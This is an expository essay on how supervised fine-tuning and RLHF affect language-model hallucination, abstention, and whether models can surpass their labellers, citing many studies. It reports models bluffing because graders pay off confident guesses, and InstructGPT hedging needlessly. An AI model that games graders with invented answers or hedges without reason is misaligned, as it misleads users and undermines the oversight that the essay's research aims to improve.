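Only 560 of the examples demonstrate the behaviour that the developer wants. Worse, the labeller abstains on 20% of the questions that the model can answer and on 20% of those it can't, so the data don't train the model to abstain more often when it lacks the fact. In reality, labellers and models both tend to know famous facts and miss obscure ones, so abstaining would have some link to the model's ignorance. But the model would learn to abstain on obscure questions in general, and would choose wrongly where its knowledge differs from the labeller's.

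### A rule for when to abstain

Developers can state the behaviour they want as a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. If the probability that the model's answer is right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-c) = p - c(1-p),$$

which is above zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 3$, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With $c = 1$, the threshold is 50%, and with $c = 9$ it is 90%. When $c = 0$, a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention, so the model should always guess.

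When $c = 3$, the model that answers all 1,000 new questions scores $600 - 3 \times 400 = -600$, which is worse than the 0 it would score by answering none. A model that answers only the 600 questions it knows scores 600.

SFT on fixed answers can't express this rule, because the target doesn't depend on $p$. The target is the labeller's text whether the model had a 2% or a 98% chance of getting the answer right. The loss never involves an answer the model generated, so there is no wrong answer to which the penalty $c$ could apply.

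SFT does reward a model for reflecting uncertainty in its probabilities. A model that can't distinguish the correct film title from three others gets the lowest loss by dividing its probability among all four. But when it generates a reply, it picks one title and states it as flatly as a near-certain fact, and the user doesn't see the probabilities.

Reinforcement learning can use the rule directly, because a grader scores the model's own answers. If the model has an internal signal that separates facts from guesses, training can teach it to say "I don't know" when the signal indicates a guess. Schulman thought models seemed able to estimate whether they knew the answer to simple questions. In his account, SFT can supply examples of expressing uncertainty or challenging a false premise, while reinforcement learning teaches the model when to do so.

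Goldberg is more cautious about how well this will work. If the model never says "I don't know", the reward has nothing to reinforce, so he suggests beginning with some SFT on abstentions. He also warns that models may learn to abstain too often, and that the sizes of the rewards are hard to get right. For the grader, he proposes training a second model to check whether the language model's answer means the same as the labeller's. The labeller would still write the 1,000 answers, but they would become an answer key instead of a script to imitate. (Goldberg also makes a separate point about demonstrations giving no negative feedback.)

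### What unknown facts do to a model

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* It was already a common conjecture by then, and they also cite a 2021 forum post by Leo Gao for it. "Hallucination" is the usual term for a plausible but false statement from a language model.

The team used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained, and short factual questions built from the database Wikidata. To test the model's knowledge, they asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 per question. If none was correct, they classed the fact as Unknown. This category covered 36% of the questions, including "Where is Benedict located?" The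 correct answer is Hubbard County, and the model's answers included Louisiana and Texas.

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, fine-tuned the model on each, and tested it on questions not in the training data. They stopped some runs when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. Others ran for 50 passes, by which time the model reproduced every training answer.

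The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped early, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown facts from the data barely changed test accuracy. After 50 passes through the data, the Unknown facts substantially reduced accuracy. With a half-and-half mixture of known and Unknown facts, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8%. With Unknown facts alone, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%.

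A simple linear formula described the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $N$ counts the training examples of each type that the model has learned and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. It explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. Learning Unknown facts equal to half the dataset would therefore cost about 4 points. The effect also carried over to types of question that were absent from the training data, so learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming who founded something.

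This is good evidence that demonstrations with unfamiliar facts can do harm, but the finding differs from what Schulman and Goldberg predicted. They expected a model to invent answers where it lacked the fact. Gekhman and colleagues also found that the model lost access to facts it had. When all the training facts were Unknown, accuracy on questions that the pretrained model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after 50 passes.

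The team attributes this to the model learning to generate answers that aren't grounded in its existing knowledge. Alternatively, the model may be giving newly learned answers to other questions, without having acquired a general tendency to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work from the same year in which learning a new fact made the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, so one would have to check how many of the wrong answers came from the training set.

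The result also bears on an objection that a reader posted under Goldberg's note. The reader argued that Schulman's picture seems to assume that fine-tuning leaves the stored facts alone, but that fine-tuning every parameter could add the missing fact, just as pretraining does. The 50-pass runs suggest that fine-tuning can add facts, but it added them slowly and made the model lose others.

How much this matters in ordinary training depends on how long the developer trains. Early stopping avoided most of the damage here, but performance peaks at different times on different tasks, and developers don't always stop at the first sign of overfitting. OpenAI, for example, kept training InstructGPT past that point.

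Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model on short questions, so their numbers may not hold for long answers. But several other results are consistent with their findings. Gekhman and colleagues describe work by Ghosal and others in which models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more factual than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues observed that SFT on more factual responses does not necessarily make a model more factual. As Gekhman and colleagues describe it, demonstrations from a model with access to retrieved documents led to worse factuality than demonstrations from a pretrained model without them. In light of such findings, Meta's Llama 3 team tried to keep its fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

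Facts a model only partly knows can be better training data than the facts it knows best. At the early stop, accuracy was 43.6% after training on facts that the model's most likely answer got right only some of the time, compared with 40.5% after training on facts the model always got right. Training on the partly known facts improved the model's handling of such facts, with almost no loss of accuracy on the well-known ones.

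### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Keeping unknown facts out of the demonstrations doesn't teach a model to abstain. Even the model with 43.6% accuracy answered every question, so it got more than half of them wrong.

But a developer who has tested the model can do more than filter. Goldberg's argument depends on nobody knowing what the model knows, and sampling 170 answers per question gives a decent estimate of that. Gekhman and colleagues took the half-and-half training set, replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know", and ran ordinary SFT. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The table converts these figures into results per 100 questions and applies the scoring rule.

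| What SFT taught for Unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at $c=0$ | Score at $c=1$ | Score at $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 43 | −14 | −128 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 36 | 14 | −31 |

By abstaining, the model gave up about 7 right answers and avoided about 35 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, abstaining raises the score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2 points. The benefit lasted through long training, since the model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered after 50 passes.

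So SFT can teach abstention if the developer first finds out what the model knows. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) helps to explain why. According to Gekhman and colleagues' summary, it shows that a fine-tuned model responds to unknown questions in the way its training data responded to unknown examples. The model answers confidently if those examples had confident answers, and abstains if they had "I don't know". This supports the step in the Schulman-Goldberg argument about what generalises, but it attributes the problem to the training answers for unfamiliar questions rather than to SFT itself.

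For this solution, the team had to run the model more than 15 million times to classify the questions, and would have to repeat the work for a model with different knowledge. The training data also fix the threshold for answering. In this experiment, "I don't know" replaced an answer only if all 170 attempts had failed, so one correct attempt was enough to keep the answer. At $c = 3$ the resulting model still scores below zero, because 61.8% is less than the 75% that the rule requires. A developer who wanted a more cautious model could also relabel some half-known facts, but would have to choose a new cut-off and train again.

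The model may also have learned to abstain too readily. It declined 41% of the test questions when training stopped early and 44% after long training. If the test questions had the same mix as the full dataset, only 36% were Unknown. Short questions with one correct answer are also the easy case, because for a long answer someone would have to decide which of its many claims the model knew.

### What InstructGPT's figures show

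OpenAI found more hallucination in InstructGPT after RLHF than after SFT alone, the opposite of what we would expect if imitation teaches models to make things up and reinforcement learning corrects this. Its labellers found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers, 8% of the SFT model's and 17% of InstructGPT's, according to a table in OpenAI's announcement that combines three sizes of model. (The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT.) Another reader of Goldberg's note pointed this out within days and said the theory would be unconvincing until somebody explained the discrepancy.

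Part of the explanation is that Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Goldberg excludes these tasks from his argument and expects supervised training to work well on them, so the SFT model's low hallucination rate is not evidence against him. But the rise under RLHF is evidence against any general claim that preference training stops models from inventing things.

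The paper's other test, TruthfulQA, comes closer to the question. It consists of 817 short questions, many of which invite a popular myth, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. These are the results for the largest models, with the standard prompt:

| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% |
| After SFT | 52% | 27% |
| InstructGPT | 71% | 69% |

SFT made the answers truer, but mostly by making them less informative. Preference training made answers that were both true and informative much more common. This favours RLHF, although at the smallest size InstructGPT was no more truthful than GPT-3. TruthfulQA also mainly tests whether models repeat myths from their pretraining text, which is a different failing from inventing an answer when they don't know one.

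Neither measurement answers the question. A proper test would first establish which facts the pretrained model had learned, then give an SFT model and its RLHF successor the same obscure questions and count the correct answers, fabricated answers and abstentions from each.

InstructGPT also had the opposite fault of hedging too much. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. The labellers could reward cautious wording, but like the people who write demonstrations, they couldn't tell whether the model had any reason to be cautious.

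### Rewards that favour guessing

Reinforcement learning improves on imitation here only if the reward makes a wrong answer worse than an abstention, and many standard ways of grading models don't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) surveyed widely used benchmarks and found that tests such as the mathematics set Omni-MATH mark answers only as correct or incorrect and give no credit for "I don't know", which corresponds to $c = 0$ in the scoring rule. A developer who trains or selects models to do well on such tests favours those that always guess, whatever the training method.

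They propose stating a confidence threshold in the test's instructions, and doing so in mainstream benchmarks rather than only in specialised tests of hallucination. A threshold $t$ corresponds to a penalty of $c = t/(1-t)$ for an error, so under the instruction "answer only if you are more than 75% sure", a wrong answer loses 3 points. *I-CALM* (2026) studies a similar incentive, rewarding models for abstaining when their confidence is low.

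Some hallucination would remain even with ideal demonstrations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derives statistical lower bounds on how often a model that predicts text well should hallucinate, even under idealised conditions. On this account, pretraining itself produces false statements, and unsuitable demonstrations add to them. Fine-tuning therefore has to suppress guesses that a good text predictor would make, as well as avoid adding false statements of its own.

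A penalty also works only if the grader notices the mistakes. Suppose a labeller applies the rule with $c = 3$ but catches only a share $s$ of the made-up answers and passes the rest as correct. A made-up answer then earns, on average,

$$(1-s) - 3s = 1 - 4s.$$

If the labeller catches half of the invented answers, the average penalty is 1 point instead of 3, and the threshold for answering falls from 75% to 50%. If the labeller catches fewer than a quarter, inventing an answer scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. With a penalty of $c$ points, the labeller has to catch more than $1/(1+c)$ of the inventions to make admitting ignorance the better choice. A larger penalty can partly make up for a weak grader, but it also does more harm when a correct answer is marked wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that automated graders have the same problem, because a language model that grades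 answers will sometimes mark an incorrect bluff as correct.

Schulman recognised this difficulty in his lecture. According to The Decoder, he said that labellers may lack the information to check a statement, and that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also said that the usual reward model learns only which of two answers is better, and gives no useful signal of how much better.

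The Bradley-Terry model does produce differences in score, but they reflect how consistently labellers choose one answer over another, and not how much harm a mistake would do. Write $r_{\text{right}}$, $r_{\text{abstain}}$ and $r_{\text{wrong}}$ for the scores of the three kinds of reply. Answering then has the higher expected reward when

$$p > \frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

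If labellers prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 95% of the time, the two gaps are equal and the threshold is 50%. The threshold would be the same for a film's title as for the safe dose of a medicine. If wrong answers are harder to spot, so that labellers prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only 73% of the time, the threshold drops to 25%.

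The signal is even weaker for longer replies. Schulman's extreme example was a single error in 100 lines of code. A comparison produces one judgment of the whole program and doesn't show which line the model should have been unsure about.

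## Whether a model can surpass the people it imitates

Better-informed labellers, or a test of what the model already knows, can fix some faults in demonstrations. Neither would help much if a model trained on people's answers could never do better than those people. Meta's researchers gave the best-known statement of this limit in their 2023 paper on Llama 2. They wrote that SFT teaches a model the whole variation among annotators, including their worst work, and that the model's performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators".

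Meta had collected 27,540 demonstrations. When the team compared 180 of them by hand with answers from the SFT model, the model's answers were often about as good, which suggested to them that labellers' time was better spent on comparisons. This result is consistent with the model being either near a ceiling or on its way to surpassing its demonstrators. Meta's researchers also conjectured that RLHF allows models to write better than annotators, because a model may try answers that even the best annotators wouldn't have written, and people can still compare them.

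### The argument for a ceiling

The argument that a model trained with SFT is no better than its demonstrators has two premises. The first is that SFT trains the model to give each answer as often as the demonstrators give it, and the second is that answers drawn in those proportions are no better than the demonstrators' own.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this. Suppose there are $k$ demonstrators, each equally likely to answer any prompt, and demonstrator $i$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, SFT produces their average:

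$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

Let $R(f)$ be the average quality of answers drawn from $f$. Because $R$ is linear in the probabilities,

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

This limit is lower than Meta's, because the model is only as good as the average demonstrator. If three demonstrators are right 50%, 60% and 85% of the time, the model is right 65% of the time.

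But the proof assumes that the developer samples from the model's distribution without adjusting it, that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every prompt, and that the model fits the demonstrations perfectly. Dropping any one of these assumptions can be enough for a model to surpass its demonstrators.

### Choosing the commonest answer

Developers can easily adjust how they sample. The usual setting is the *temperature* $\tau$, which raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one:

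$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, a 60–40 split between two answers becomes 69–31, and at 0.1 it becomes 98–2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. For a model that fits its demonstrations, this is the answer most demonstrators gave, so a low temperature works like a vote among them. An SFT model trained on labellers who are right 70% of the time would therefore match their accuracy at temperature 1, but could exceed it at a lower temperature.

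How much the vote helps depends on whether demonstrators make the same errors. Suppose two large groups of demonstrators are both right 60% of the time. In Group A, 60% of people get each question right, and the others scatter over several wrong answers. In Group B, 80% of people are right on two thirds of the questions, but on the remaining third only 20% are right and the other 80% all make the same mistake.

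| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Model sampled at temperature 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Model that gives its most likely answer | 100% | 67% |

For both groups, the accuracy in the last row is the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. Group A's mistakes are random error, which the vote removes. Group B's shared mistake is systematic error, and the vote makes it worse by lowering the model's accuracy from 20% to 0% on the questions where people share the mistake.

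Whether the model surpasses the best people in Group B depends on who makes the mistake. Suppose the same fifth of the group always avoids it but is otherwise no better than the rest. That fifth answers 87% of all questions correctly, and everyone else answers 53% correctly. The model, at 67%, is more accurate than most of its demonstrators but less accurate than the fifth who avoid the mistake.

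Lowering the temperature from 1 to $\tau$ acts like a vote because it reweights each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r = \log p$, $p$ is the model's original probability for the answer, and $\beta = \tau/(1-\tau)$. This has the same effect as RLHF with a reward that depends only on how common an answer is. Such a reward is good when people err independently but bad when they share a misconception.

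Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can surpass even a single expert who usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks at random. The model does this by choosing the expert's most common answer, which is the best one.

Voting works better for short answers than for long ones, because two correct paragraphs almost never match. Developers also apply temperature to one token at a time, and choosing the most likely token at each step may not produce the answer most people would give.

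### Chess players and their blunders

Chess is a good place to test whether a model can surpass the people it imitates because ratings measure skill. Zhang and colleagues trained small models to predict the next move in human games from lichess.org, each on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models received only the moves as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each model, the team had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

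At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about a 1,500 level. They surpassed their best demonstrators only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass its best demonstrators at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a weak player may play reasonably well until one bad blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

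They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety. In common positions, moves varied less in the games of players rated up to 1,500 than in the lower-rated sets. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. This is plausible, but moves could vary less either because better players share mistakes or because they agree on good moves, and the measurement doesn't separate the two.

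Zhang and colleagues also tested existing language models on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures improved their answers. This is weaker evidence, since nobody knows how well the people who wrote the models' training text would have answered the same questions. The team claims only that the model removes errors, and says its results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

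### Demonstrators who know different things

A vote can give the right answer even when most demonstrations are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs about an invented world, whose facts it could not have learned in pretraining. They simulated 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent random errors about the rest. The model's most likely answers were right more than 80% of the time. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

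Real people's errors are rarely so independent, as Abreu and colleagues point out, so they also studied a way past the ceiling that doesn't depend on a vote. It works when people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, and half of the prompts come from each field. Each of them is right 70% of the time overall. If the developer hands out prompts at random, 70% of the demonstrations are right, but if each expert writes 90% of the answers in their own field, then

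$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

of the demonstrations are right. A model that copies this mixture at temperature 1 is more accurate than either expert.

For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r$ is an expert's average score on a prompt and $g$ is the share of answers to that prompt which the expert writes. The better expert on a prompt has to write more of the answers to it. In the example, the expression equals $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, and with prompts handed out at random it is zero.

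The team then simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model still became highly accurate when there were enough experts and they kept closely enough to their own subjects. People who write on the web choose their subjects, so pretraining text probably has some of this structure. Contractors answer the prompts they receive, so a developer who wants the same benefit has to send medical prompts to doctors and legal prompts to lawyers.

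A model might also combine facts that no single person knew together. If one expert writes where a company has its headquarters and another writes which river runs through that city, a model may be able to name the river in the company's home city. Abreu and colleagues tested two-step questions like this and concluded that combining facts this way depends on having sufficiently varied experts. Combining facts goes beyond removing errors, but someone must still have supplied each fact.

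### Strong students of weak supervisors

The proof also assumes that the model fits its demonstrations perfectly. A pretrained model already has a lot of relevant knowledge, and it may learn what the task is from a short fine-tuning run without learning all the demonstrators' mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small models in place of human labellers. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when the student, which has learned only from the small model's labels, does better than the small model. The team measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

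$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the supervisor's errors cost it nothing. In an image-recognition test, for instance, the older model AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. A newer model reached 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, so its PGR was $7.6/18.3$, or about 0.42.

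The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. Reward models usually recovered only about 10%.

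Burns and colleagues improved results on the language tasks by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

None of this contradicts the proof. The team expects that a student trained on unlimited labels would imitate the supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. In practice, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as the student began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern in synthetic experiments. Students with good pretraining soon outperformed their supervisor, levelled off, and slowly declined with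 too much training, while students with poor pretraining never outperformed it.

The student can also end up better than either model was at the start. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. It attributes the gain to differences in what the two models have learned. The supervisor's labels can correct the student on some questions, while the student keeps its existing knowledge on others.

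### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also used a set of science questions to test how the kind of error matters. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes, and it barely improved on the supervisor. In another, the team flipped correct labels at random until they were no more accurate than the first supervisor's, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. This is the same difference as between Groups A and B, here with the demonstrators' accuracy held equal and only the pattern of errors changed.

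Theoretical work suggests that a student model can become more accurate than the weak labels it is trained on, but not in every case. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) describes an idealised setting in which the weak labels look almost like random guesses and the student can imitate them perfectly, yet it still learns the right answer if it has enough of them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that when the weak labels are biased, ordinary training on them does not in general converge on the truth.

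Whether a language model can surpass the people it imitates depends a lot on whether their mistakes are easy for it to copy, and there is reason to think that they are. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments had not practised predicting what small models get wrong, and larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But language models get practice at predicting human mistakes, because they learn from an enormous amount of human text that includes popular misconceptions. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may be too optimistic about human supervision for this reason. They also note that the pretraining text probably contained human-level answers to similar tasks, which made the ability easy to draw out. The image test partly answers this second worry, because the newer model had never seen classification labels in pretraining.

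Students don't always outperform their supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained students on images that differed from those used to train the supervisor. For 11 of 19 types of image corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor.

### Learning from a weaker model's written solutions

Most of these experiments used labels of a word or less, much shorter than the paragraphs that labellers write. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, came closer by running SFT on complete mathematical solutions. Their student, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, solved 60.2% of problems on the MATH test before this training. The teachers were smaller Qwen models that had already learned to write out long reasoning through reinforcement learning.

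| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student after SFT on all solutions | Student after SFT on correct solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |

The student beat its teacher in every case. When trained on the larger teacher's correct solutions, it came close to the 80.2% it reached through its own reinforcement learning. But when trained on all of the smaller teacher's solutions, it scored 20 points above the teacher and 8 points below its own starting score. A model can therefore get worse by imitating a demonstrator and still outperform that demonstrator.

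Keeping only the correct solutions added 17 points with the smaller teacher and 8 with the larger one. This filtering required knowing the right answers, so the results in the last column depend on judgement as well as imitation, as they would with any filter on demonstrations.

Yuan and colleagues find that a teacher's ability to produce well-structured reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy. The student may mainly have learned the habit of working through a problem at length, and then used its own better mathematics in the steps. If so, the teachers were weaker than the student at mathematics but better at the skill they taught it.

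A more recent result calls for some caution, although it looks like a near-complete solution to learning from weak labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for better training methods. The newsletter Import AI covered the work in April 2026. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

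The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the PGR of each, which a developer without correct labels could not do. The models were also small, with 0.5 billion parameters for the supervisor and 4 billion for the student. The best method carried over to mathematics and coding. But when the team tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's own preferences properly, and don't see the result as a fundamental limit.

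### Whether SFT only draws out existing ability

If weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model already has, ordinary demonstrations may mostly do the same. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a labeller's limited knowledge would hardly matter, because the labeller would only be showing the model how to present knowledge it already has.

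"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea by running SFT on a 65-billion-parameter model with only 1,000 demonstrations. Of these, 750 came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, the researchers wrote 200 themselves in a consistent style, and 50 came from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers compared the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 demonstrations.

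A thousand examples can't contain the knowledge needed for all these prompts, so most of it must have come from pretraining. The comparison with DaVinci003 is weaker evidence about RLHF, because the two systems started from different pretrained models. Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows how a model could surpass its labellers, but not that LIMA did, because they never compared it with the people who wrote its demonstrations.

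Later work supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance on reasoning tasks kept improving significantly with more fine-tuning examples, and that models could learn to use new knowledge. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of what later training teaches. That part accounted for a large share of the gains, especially in safety and avoiding toxic language, but not all of them.

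Some of the disagreement is over definitions. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), some supporters point out that adaptation needs few examples, others that it changes few parameters, and others that it works with no training at all. Critics assume that if a model already has an ability, a little fine-tuning should bring out all of it. A model could meet one of these standards and fail another.

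The ceiling argument depends on whose work the model imitates. Pretraining is imitation too, of a vast number of writers who include the leading experts in most fields. An SFT model that correctly answers questions its labellers could not may just be repeating what better-informed people wrote, so it need not have surpassed everyone it learned from. Where SFT teaches a skill that pretraining left weak, as Raghavendra and colleagues' reasoning results suggest it can, demonstration quality should matter more.

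### Tasks that few labellers could do

Models now outperform nearly all possible labellers on some tasks, so the question is no longer mostly about the future. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Very few people could write a solution to one of these problems for a model to imitate.

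This shows that for a growing number of prompts, an ordinary labeller's demonstration would be worse than the answer the model could already give. SFT on labellers' demonstrations for those prompts risks repeating what happened to Yuan and colleagues' student model when it learned from the smaller teacher. How far imitation can go remains unclear from this evidence, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is now central to training such models.

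### The ceiling that remains

Meta's stated ceiling is too low. A model can surpass its most skilled demonstrators when they make different mistakes, when each of them writes mainly about what they know best, or when pretraining has already taught the model better. It is still limited by mistakes that the demonstrators share and that it can learn to predict. If SFT continues until the model fits the demonstrations, and the developer takes its most likely answers, the model is right only where the right answer is the most common one in the data. It can then perform worse than it could have before SFT.

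Stopping early can preserve some of the model's own knowledge, but a developer has to know when to stop. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues raised PGR by about 15 percentage points by stopping when accuracy on correct labels peaked. They describe this as cheating, because a developer who had those labels wouldn't need the weak supervisor. When they chose the stopping point using only the weak labels, they lost about 10 of those 15 points.

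## Why judging answers may work where writing them fails

A person who can't solve a crossword clue can usually tell whether a suggested word fits it. Developers who train on comparisons hope that labellers' judgments can likewise provide a useful target on prompts where their own demonstrations would be poor. Meta's Llama 2 team compared this ability to judge answers with people's ability to appreciate art they couldn't make.

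Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) stated this idea early, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed training agents against a reward model, assuming that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Researchers now call this difference in difficulty the *generation-verification gap*.

To give a demonstration, Leike and colleagues argue, a person has to know a nearly optimal way to do the task, including which of many steps will turn out to matter. A person who judges only the outcome leaves that to the agent. They mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, so nobody would have demonstrated it, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. (Go has a clear winner, which most of the tasks people give to language models don't.)

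For language models, the argument holds only if people can recognise better answers than they can write and the model produces such answers at least occasionally. A reward model must also extend the labellers' judgements to answers that nobody has compared, and training must make the high-scoring answers more common.

The labellers' judgement doesn't have to be very good. Take a model that gives a good answer 30% of the time, and a labeller who could also write a good one 30% of the time. Of all pairs of the model's answers, 9% contain two good ones and 42% contain exactly one. If the labeller picks the good answer from a mixed pair 80% of the time, the chosen answer is good in

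$$0.09 + 0.8 \times 0.42 \approx 0.43$$

of cases. Random choices would leave the figure at 30%, and a labeller who picked the bad answer 60% of the time would lower it to 26%. So the labeller only has to do better than a coin toss on this model's answers, which is a much weaker demand than writing a good one. But a labeller with a systematic error can make the model worse.

### How often a good answer turns up

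If a model gives a good answer with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent samples is good is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 5\%$ and 20 samples, this is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

| Probability of a good answer | 4 samples | 9 samples | 20 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 37% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 4% | 9% | 18% | 63% |
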